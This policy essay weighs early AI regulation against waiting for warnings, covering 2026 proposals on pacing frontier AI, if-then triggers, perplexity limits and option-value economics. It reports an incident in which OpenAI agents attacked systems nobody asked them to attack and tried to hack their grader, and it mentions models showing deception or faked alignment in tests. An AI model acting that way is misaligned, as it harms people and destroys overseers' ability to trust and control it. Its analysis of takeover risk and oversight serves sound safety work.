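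A company that noticed a danger might still be unable to stop safely. If it held back a powerful model, a rival state could steal the model or its underlying methods and continue. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, Christiano said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he expects to take months, possibly a year. He admitted that his view is not widely held. His reasons included hundreds of new mathematical results from AI in about a month, and the evaluator METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic.

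Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shares much of this worry but wants a slowdown rather than a stop. In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that safety advocates had mostly asked for measures that kept options open. He granted that the right policies had been hard to design while AI's radical effects had yet to appear, which is close to Ball's argument for waiting.

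In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that two developments had changed his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was doing more of the work of building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

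In his view, a pause made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, getting democratic countries to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

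In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on five principles. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes many of the details.

1. *Risk assessment requirements.* Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
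3. *Embedded evaluators.* Independent evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees.
4. *Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.* For perhaps 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the period.
5. *Pacing the frontier of AI.* Capabilities would advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

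The government could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

In the introduction to this second essay, Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. For now, the company has promised an experimental waiting period of 14 days. It has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

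Those who expect an abrupt transition find such delays inadequate. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, modelled the waiting periods as if they applied to every improvement. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since research would continue in the meantime. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate a longer slowdown with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) was nearly speechless at how little 14 days would achieve.

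Others question who should set the pace of AI development, and how. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A limit also needs a metric, and OpenAI's chief scientist suggested pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss figures but noted that they do not capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

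A sceptic's lower estimate of the chance of an imminent intelligence explosion does not by itself make waiting safe. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would make AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance above 50 per cent. Both thought the danger serious enough to need a plan.

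Early laws take time too, which is a harder problem for this argument. If superintelligence could arrive within a year and Congress may need several years to act, a bill introduced now would probably also come too late. Christiano therefore proposes a remedy that companies could adopt at once. An abrupt transition is a strong reason for emergency powers and for commitments that companies can make immediately. Ordinary legislation would help mainly if the transition took several years, but then a government that waited might also have some time to act. Amodei, for example, changed his mind and called for a slowdown after he had seen faster progress and a real incident.

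## The case for preparing now and restricting on a trigger

A government can do much of the slow work of regulation before it knows whether AI needs restricting. It can hire people who understand the models, require developers to report what they know, and settle which test result would justify which rule. Some people who take this middle position want only information and capable institutions for now, while others also want to agree on the restrictions in advance, so that a test result brings them into force without a new debate.

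### Rules that produce evidence

Calls to wait for evidence usually assume that it will turn up, which Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. Developers hold most of the relevant information and have reasons to keep it to themselves. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly warn companies against writing down dangers they notice, because an opposing lawyer could use the document in court. Some harms are also hard to study in a laboratory, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. A government that waits for evidence may therefore wait a long time even if the danger is growing, and the tobacco and fossil fuel industries have profited from such delays.

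Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, because these improve that understanding. All 15 of the goals they propose are about process.

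| Group | What governments would arrange |
|---|---|
| Institutions | A public institute researches risks, evaluates systems and recommends good practice |
| Documentation | Developers register frontier models, describe their scale and intended use, assess the risks and have outsiders assess them too. They also document their plans for reducing risk, monitoring after release, security, computing resources and shutdown procedures |
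| Accountability | Authorities see these documents in full and the public sees redacted versions. Courts can compare a defendant's documents with those of similar companies |
| Other practices | Developers label AI-generated content and report serious incidents, and the law protects whistleblowers |

The comparison in court is meant to keep the paperwork from becoming a formality, since a company with much thinner safety records than its rivals would look careless to a judge. None of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed in February 2025 had adopted this measure. The European Union had enacted nine of the 15 goals in full and five in part. Britain's government had said it would legislate once understanding of the risks had matured, but it had adopted only one of the measures meant to improve that understanding, the institute.

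Casper and colleagues disagree with their opponents less than their tone suggests. One of their main targets is an article in which 17 researchers wrote that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. A duty to register a model is hardly a highly committal policy. Ball, too, supported SB 53, which mostly requires disclosure.

Casper and colleagues answer the complaint about cost by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already promised to carry out the most burdensome measures, such as risk assessments. This is less reassuring for a smaller developer whose model crosses the legal threshold. But a badly drawn threshold does much less damage when it triggers paperwork than when it triggers a ban, which is why Casper and colleagues are willing to use computation and cost as rough criteria.

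### Radical optionality

Documents are of little use to a government without staff who can understand them. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* is mainly about this problem. They see a real possibility that AI will bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within about ten years. They expect the benefits to outweigh the risks, and don't claim to know what form the technology will take or how best to govern it. But they are confident that it will eventually need some governance, and that competent institutions take years to build.

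They reject leaving the matter to the market, because companies under competitive pressure invest too little in preventing harm to others. They also reject strict precautionary rules. Such rules start from uncertainty about the risks, so they give little guidance on what to regulate. Winter and Bullock would instead have governments prepare to regulate, by acquiring:

- powers to demand information about frontier models, and staff who can analyse it and keep it secure
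- channels through which employees can report dangers without retaliation
- arrangements for sharing what they learn with close allies
- legal definitions that officials can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute
- the capacity to test models before release
- voluntary security standards that protect model weights throughout the supply chain.

The flexible definitions would address one of Ball's objections to early laws. If models start to rewrite their own weights as they work, an agency could change which systems a rule covers without going back to the legislature. The drawback is that unelected officials would decide how broadly the rule applies.

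Winter and Bullock say that the burden on companies would be negligible and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is believable for hiring staff and protecting whistleblowers. It is less believable for testing, because their proposal includes mandatory tests, and a developer waiting for results loses part of the few months it has to earn back the cost of training. They also argue that if AI might transform society so soon, almost anything that even slightly improves the odds is worth its cost. That argument is too broad, because someone could also use it to defend a ban on training large models.

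### How a trigger works

A well-staffed agency still has to decide when to act. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who had worked on the idea with METR, explains how to make that decision in advance. A developer commits to having certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delaying release or further development until they are. People who think the capability is imminent can sign because they expect safeguards soon, and so can people who think it will never arrive, because they expect to pay only for some tests.

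In Karnofsky's example, the threat is that a model could act as the expert adviser that most would-be terrorists lack. He turns this threat into a "tripwire", a precise description of the capability that a model must not have without safeguards. His hypothetical attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon.

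Nobody can run that experiment, so testers need substitutes. They can give novices comparable laboratory work with a harmless organism, with and without the model's help. They can have a human expert play the model's role, to learn which steps novices find hardest, and then test the model on those steps. Most often they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through the whole project, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, with the safeguards due when tests suggest that the model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has reached it.

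Under the safeguards in his example, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them. A developer that cannot do this should not release the model or even keep it.

By 2024 three companies had published policies along these lines. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded risk in four areas as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk with safeguards in place was medium or lower, and could keep developing it only if that risk was high or lower. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required stricter security and safety measures at each higher level of capability. Google DeepMind also defined critical capability levels, but planned to choose safeguards case by case. DeepMind therefore had more flexibility to respond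 to surprises, but outsiders had fewer specific commitments to hold it to.

### The gap between the precursor and the danger

Some models might be too dangerous to create, for instance because they could break out of the developer's computers. Testing the finished model would be too late, so developers look for a precursor, an ability they expect to appear before the dangerous one. For example, a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated software with a hidden way in for an attacker. Testers devise tasks as a proxy for the precursor, and the developer stops developing the model when it can do them.

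*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the assumptions behind this procedure. The precursor must really be necessary for the danger, the tasks must be a good measure of it, and the testers must get the model to do its best. Most importantly, the gap between the precursor and the danger, in both computation and time, must be large enough for someone to notice the precursor and prevent the danger. The paper argues that this last assumption "cannot be robustly justified", because nobody has a method for predicting the size of the gap or even whether there is one. Both abilities might result from the same improvement and arrive together.

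The gap needed between a precursor and the dangerous capability depends on what the developer does when it finds the precursor. Suppose a company tests its models every two months and needs a month to get a result. A precursor could then exist for three months before the company knows. If the company stops training at once, any gap longer than three months is enough. If it keeps training while it spends another six months building safeguards, the gap has to be longer than nine months. A ten-month gap is long enough in either case. But if AI doubles the speed of research and the safety work does not speed up too, the same gap lasts only five months, which is enough only if the company stops at once. A promise to pause is therefore much more valuable when progress is accelerating, which is also when pausing would set the company back most.

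Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to independent experts, and to stop development of high-risk systems unless the assumptions are very likely to hold. They think some of the assumptions could hold for deliberate misuse, because testers can try to anticipate what human criminals would do. But they see no way to justify several of them for AI that acts on its own. A regulator who agreed would have to halt much frontier development immediately, so their proposal belongs to the case for acting first. One can share their doubts about the assumptions without accepting the proposal, and conclude that companies should test more often and set their triggers earlier.

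### Anthropic's declaration of November 2026

Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and in November 2026 the company declared that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to meet it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic says its Mythos 5.2 model does not seem close to doing. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that capabilities advance as far in one year as they normally would in two. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips, and the trend must seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. Anthropic has to respond when it observes or expects such a doubling.

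The declaration appeared in Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned investors that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this judgement on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

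It makes sense for a trigger to count expected progress, because benchmarks reveal faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a trigger that required observation would always go off late. But outsiders have trouble checking forecasts. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and Zinner notes that this included forecasts for future models. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers speed up. If so, publishing the facts that would justify restrictions would also make the danger worse. Casper and colleagues' rule that authorities see full documents while the public sees redacted versions would suit this case well.

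Even past progress was hard to judge. Anthropic's risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which had read the unredacted report, calculated 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. With estimates this uncertain, a company can honestly report either that it has crossed the threshold or that it has not.

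The consequences were mild. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to record all its critical development work and have AI search the records for threats from staff or models. It also plans more security research, systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, and risk reports that outsiders review. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, as part of its preparation, in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months before the target date. None of these plans would slow research down, though Amodei separately promised some short delays. The policy's more demanding measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

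### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In the same weeks, OpenAI's leaders suggested a trigger that doesn't refer to any particular danger. It uses perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is the pretraining loss. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and raising that probability to one half lowers the perplexity to 2.

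Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the proposal in a post that *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes. Pachocki argued that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expected more "transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity falls to about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be and warned that developers might not be testing for them. He wanted developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross it until they could understand and monitor AI much better. One possible milestone was developing a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

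A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman put the idea in more political terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also says it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

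A general measure such as loss has an advantage over a tripwire, because nobody has to list every possible threat beforehand. On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic agreed that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he also saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's concerns: companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the time under the limit to find better ways to train models.

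OpenAI's history shows how far models can improve without a lower loss. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, found little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4, OpenAI could have built GPT-5.2 without reaching it.

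A company could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to words with a Z in them. Auditors would spot this trick, but might miss a subtler one. Even honest companies' scores can be hard to compare, because each company divides text into pieces, called tokens, in a different way. Suppose two models each give a word a probability of one sixteenth. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity on that word is 16. If the second splits it into two tokens and gives each a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit than they are. Larsen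 and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily.

Larsen and colleagues, like Anthropic, worry about research that continues under the limit. Companies would keep finding better training methods without using them. Capabilities could then jump when the limit ended, when one company broke it, or when a thief passed the methods to a rival, and a sudden jump leaves the least time to respond. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal because the delay would be real and companies could add limits on research later. It is also unclear when a company could safely go past the limit. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon.

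### Weakened triggers and expanding agencies

People who want stronger rules doubt that companies will honour a trigger once doing so becomes expensive. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical promise in 2020 to pause AI development if models showed signs of deception or pretended to be aligned. Models have since done this, or nearly done it, and development has continued. The example is a little unfair, since nobody made the promise, and anyone who had might have meant something worse than the behaviour researchers have seen in tests. But people do get used to abilities that would have alarmed them a few years earlier, which is a good reason to write the trigger down beforehand.

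A written commitment may not be enough. Karnofsky reported in 2024 that Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development if necessary to keep its safeguards in step with its models. Two years later, the policy separated what Anthropic would do alone from the stricter measures it would want everyone to take. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits, and thought regulators should eventually enforce them. Until then, he suggested an escape clause that would free a company from its commitments if a rival that ignored them was close to building a more capable model. The clause is reasonable for each company, but if several companies are at a similar stage, one that ignores its commitments could release all the others from theirs.

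Some revision is necessary, because the tests are new and many will turn out to be poor. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues that releasing policies early and improving them with experience may be the best hope of reducing risk fast enough. But a company may make the same change because it has learned something or because it is no longer willing to keep its commitment. A public record of old commitments, such as the one Anthropic keeps, helps outsiders judge which. A statute would be harder to weaken than a company's policy, but also harder to correct if its trigger was badly chosen.

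Opponents of early regulation worry instead that an agency with expert staff, a testing laboratory and the power to demand information has most of what it needs to license models, and may start doing so before anyone has shown a danger. Casper and colleagues reply that if reporting rules lead to restrictions, it will be because policymakers found the information persuasive, and that a democratic society should not need protection from information. This is a good answer if officials act on what they learn, but they may also act because they already have the means. The federal testing programme of June 2026, which Ball thought had turned from voluntary into compulsory, may be an example. A published trigger would have restrained officials as well as companies, because a developer could have used the agreed test to show that its model had not reached the threshold.

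## How reliable a warning must be for waiting to pay

Critics of precautionary AI rules often argue for waiting because regulators will know more later. One critic, whom *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, wants such rules "postponed to a time when regulators would enjoy greater knowledge". Economists have studied this argument since the 1970s, mostly for forests and pollution, and can say when it holds. Whether it holds for AI depends on how likely the danger is, how much harm it would do, how much of that harm an early rule would prevent, what the rule would cost, and how often a warning would lead to effective action in time.

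### The value of keeping a choice open

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that a government could clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, and nobody yet knows what the forest is worth. Suppose, with invented figures, that clearing it now yields 100 for certain. Preserving it has a 50% chance of yielding 180, if it holds valuable genetic information, and otherwise yields nothing. Preservation is worth 90 on average, so a government that had to decide today would clear the forest.

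If the government waits a year, it loses 10 in crops but finds out what the forest contains. Half the time it keeps a forest worth 180, and half the time it clears the land for 90, which averages 135. Waiting is therefore worth 35 more than the best decision today. Environmental economists call this gain quasi-option value, which is closely related to real option value in finance.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) established the general result that a planner who replaces an uncertain future benefit with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner doesn't mind risk. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. This is because someone who waits can pick the better option in each possible future, while someone who decides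 now must pick one option for all of them. Mathematically, if A and B are the uncertain values of the two options, the average of max(A, B) is never less than the larger of the two averages.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, showed that this value is the same as the value of a firm's option to postpone an investment. The value disappears if the decision maker learns nothing by waiting, or learns something too late to act on it. According to *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980), a firm should commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected information is worth.

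Not every postponed decision is an option in this sense. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of companies adopting AI, notes that an option requires a credible right to act later and a limit on the possible loss. A government that waits to regulate AI normally keeps the legal right to act, but nothing limits its loss if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model in the meantime.

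### Why both sides can claim irreversibility

Arrow and Fisher's result favours leaving a forest standing because clearing it is hard to undo. Advocates of early AI rules can apply the same reasoning to the release of a dangerous open model, which is just as hard to undo. Ball uses this reasoning to argue against early rules, because laws also become entrenched.

Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, explains why both arguments can be valid. A rule imposes costs that nobody can recover, such as the price of new equipment, which is a reason to wait, but it also prevents damage that nobody could repair, which is a reason to hurry. According to work by Charles Kolstad that Pindyck cites, faster learning justifies polluting less now if a policy has no unrecoverable costs, but could justify polluting either more or less if it has some.

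In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) gives the example of a policy that costs $2 billion and prevents an expected $2.5 billion in pollution damage, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But in ten years society will learn whether each ton of pollution does half as much damage as it does now or one and a half times as much. Waiting until then, and adopting the policy only if the damage is high, is worth $87 million more than adopting it immediately.

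Fairly small changes reverse this result. If the pollutant disappears at 1 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, acting now is better by $162 million. If the rate stays at 2 per cent but the government can recover 90 per cent of the policy's cost by repealing it, acting now is better by $98 million. The second change matters for AI because legislators can make a law easy to repeal, such as by giving it an expiry date. The type of rule also matters, because a company can stop filing reports the day a reporting rule ends but may never get back the researchers it lost during a ban on training.

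Pindyck also found that greater uncertainty about the damage can strengthen the case for waiting if the average damage stays the same. In his model, society adopts the policy after bad news anyway, so the benefit of waiting comes from avoiding a needless policy after good news. This assumes that a late policy still works. If the harm could occur before the policy takes effect, the bad outcome matters a great deal in deciding whether to wait.

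*Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but slow learning and a risk of rapid tipping favour early action.

Economists have also asked whether expecting better science is itself a reason for precaution. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) compare two societies that face the same risk from a possibly toxic product, only one of which expects to learn more about it. That society has a reason to postpone its sacrifices until it knows whether they are necessary (the paper's "learn then act" strategy). But if it uses more of the product while it waits, it faces a larger risk later, which is a reason to "act then learn".

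Gollier and colleagues found that expecting to learn more later justifies earlier prevention only if people's prudence, meaning their tendency to save more when future income becomes less certain, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For one standard family of preferences, this is true only of people who value each further doubling of their income more than the one before. Gollier and colleagues call such conditions quite restrictive but plausible. In a later chapter, Gollier and Treich conclude that the advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has "a weak economic basis", because other effects can outweigh the value of flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* is more favourable to the advice, finding that the effect holds in more cases than economists had recognised, though not in all.

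So neither side can settle the timing of AI rules by pointing out that something is irreversible. They have to compare how bad each mistake would be.

### Delaying the technology or delaying the rule

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the idea to AI. In its model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors using it cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, so the best course is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in the sectors where it could do the least damage.

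Their numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance of an eventual disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After 20 years without one, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors using the technology cannot give it up. If the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, the best path reaches full adoption in about 40 years. If it adds 1.8 points, full adoption takes almost 60 years.

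In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and a short delay sacrifices little when the benefits will keep growing for decades. When the possible damage is small, faster growth instead makes faster adoption best. Companies adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage, so Acemoglu and Lensman consider taxes and temporary bans in the most dangerous sectors.

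This is an argument for delaying use of the technology. Companies would not wait that long voluntarily, so the government needs rules from the start, which is the opposite of a wait-and-see policy. One assumption of the model is that society learns about the danger equally fast however few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might teach people more or increase the risk, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation prevented misuse.

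### A break-even calculation

A simpler model compares an early rule with a late one. All its numbers are invented.

Suppose a dangerous capability has a probability p = 0.1 of causing serious harm, with a loss of L = 100. An early rule costs 2 and prevents the whole loss. A government that waits pays 3 for a late response, which costs more because it is rushed. The late response prevents the loss only if the warning leads to action in time, which happens with probability w. If AI is safe, there is still a 10 per cent chance that a false alarm makes the government pay for the response.

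If AI is dangerous, waiting leads to a loss of 3 with probability w and 100 otherwise. The chance of danger is 0.1, so this case adds 10 − 9.7w to the expected loss. False alarms add 0.9 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.27. The expected loss from waiting is therefore 10.27 − 9.7w, compared with 2 from acting early. Waiting has the lower expected loss only if w is above about 0.85.

The break-even point moves a long way when the assumptions change. The table changes one at a time.

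| Assumption (invented figures) | Cost of acting early | Cost of waiting | Waiting is cheaper if w exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 2 | 10.27 − 9.7w | 0.85 |
| The loss is 20 | 2 | 2.27 − 1.7w | 0.16 |
| The early rule prevents only half the loss | 7 | 10.27 − 9.7w | 0.34 |
| The early rule costs 5 | 5 | 10.27 − 9.7w | 0.54 |
| The probability of danger is 0.02 | 2 | 2.29 − 1.94w | 0.15 |
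| Half of safe cases produce a false alarm | 2 | 11.35 − 9.7w | 0.96 |

Someone who expects a moderate loss, or doubts that legislators can write an effective rule in advance, can reasonably wait even if warnings are unreliable. But if they expect a catastrophe that a rule would prevent without much burden, waiting makes sense only if the warning is very reliable. People can therefore disagree about waiting even if they agree about how well tests work and how fast governments move.

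False alarms matter less than missed dangers in the original example, because a needless response counts as a loss of 3 and a missed danger as a loss of 100. A more sensitive test usually catches more real dangers but raises more false alarms. With these figures, a government should accept such a test if it adds no more than about 3.6 percentage points of false alarms in safe cases for each percentage point it adds to w.

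The balance is different when failures are mild compared with the harm done by responding to warnings. *RESCUE* (2026) studied monitors that stop and reset a robot when they expect it to fail. One monitor caught 88 per cent of failures, but its false-alarm rate was 7.25 per cent, and above about 1 per cent the resets did more harm than good. A regulator that halted AI projects at every doubtful sign could also do more harm than good, on a larger scale.

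A reassuring test result also needs more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a regulator who thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To rule out a harm rate of 1 in 100, the regulator needs at least 915 tests. To rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000, the regulator needs at least 92,097, which is beyond existing practice.

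### Why several fairly good links make a poor warning

The probability w is the chance that testers detect the capability, the result reaches the authority in time, and the authority puts a measure into effect before the harm. Suppose the chance of detection is 0.8, the chance of timely reporting after detection is 0.7, and the chance of timely action after a timely report is 0.6. Each step is more likely to succeed than fail, but w is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or only about 0.34.

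With the original figures, waiting then costs about 7, compared with 2 for the early rule. If the loss is 20, waiting costs 1.70, slightly less than the early rule. If the early rule prevents only half the original loss, the two policies cost almost exactly the same.

To reach an overall chance of 0.85 with three equally reliable steps, each would have to succeed about 95 per cent of the time. Improving only one step isn't enough. Perfect detection would raise the overall chance from 0.34 to only 0.42 if reporting and action stayed the same. The overall chance can never exceed the least reliable step's chance of success, so a government that acts in time only 60 per cent of the time cannot get above 0.6, however good its testers are.

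If a prepared law and trained staff raise the chance of timely action from 0.6 to 0.9, w rises to about 0.50 and the expected cost of waiting falls by 1.63. A government that has decided to wait should therefore be willing to pay up to 1.63 for this preparation. With the original figures, it would still do better to adopt the early rule, if it could.

Like Ball's three beliefs, these steps are not independent, so each probability has to take the earlier steps into account.

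### Benefits forgone, partial success and information

The harm from an early rule includes benefits that people miss or receive late, such as a medicine delayed because the rule held back the model used to discover it. These losses are hard to count, and they differ greatly between a duty to report and a ban on training. Much of Ball's case is that the harm is greater than it looks, because a bad early law may last. If it were more than 10.27 in the original example, waiting would do less harm even if no warning ever came in time.

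Late action may also prevent some of the loss. If a response that misses the deadline still costs 3 but prevents half the loss, the cost of waiting becomes 5.57 − 5w and the break-even w falls from 0.85 to about 0.71. Preventing half the loss is plausible for a series of cyberattacks that a government could interrupt, but less plausible for a single catastrophe.

The model also treats the quality of the warning as independent of the policy. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher similarly assumed that information about the forest arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. With AI, some information comes only from building and using the technology, so an early ban could prevent people from learning whether the ban was necessary. Other information comes only from rules, such as the reporting duties that Casper and colleagues want.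 A cheap reporting rule may be worth adopting early because it raises w, even if it prevents no harm directly.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model two ways to learn about a technology's effects. Scaling it up reveals them but may be irreversible, while waiting reveals some of them safely but delays the benefits. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when a regulator doesn't know what a company will learn or how far its interests differ from society's, the best worst-case guarantee comes from capping how fast the company may scale up and adjusting the cap as the regulator learns. Going slowly keeps open the option of stopping later. The proof supports limits that change with the evidence, but the regulator has to be able to enforce a limit before there is evidence of danger.

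How much an early limit prevents also depends on how people use the extra time. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company that must keep its monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and finish no more than 12 months late. In a scenario based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without new safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk almost six times. Each halving would take 2.9 months with all the company's computing power, for a total of about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 per cent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. A late pause cannot make up for risks the company took before the pause. If the research went badly, an early rule might prevent much less than the full loss, and a less reliable warning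 would then be enough to justify waiting.

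## Whether AI capabilities grow smoothly or appear suddenly

Ball's 2024 case for waiting depended partly on his doubt that models would leap from fairly harmless to capable of causing a catastrophe. Researchers have argued about such leaps since 2022, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they measure. Models' ability to predict text improves very smoothly, but their scores on a particular task may stay near zero for years and then rise sharply.

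### Scaling laws

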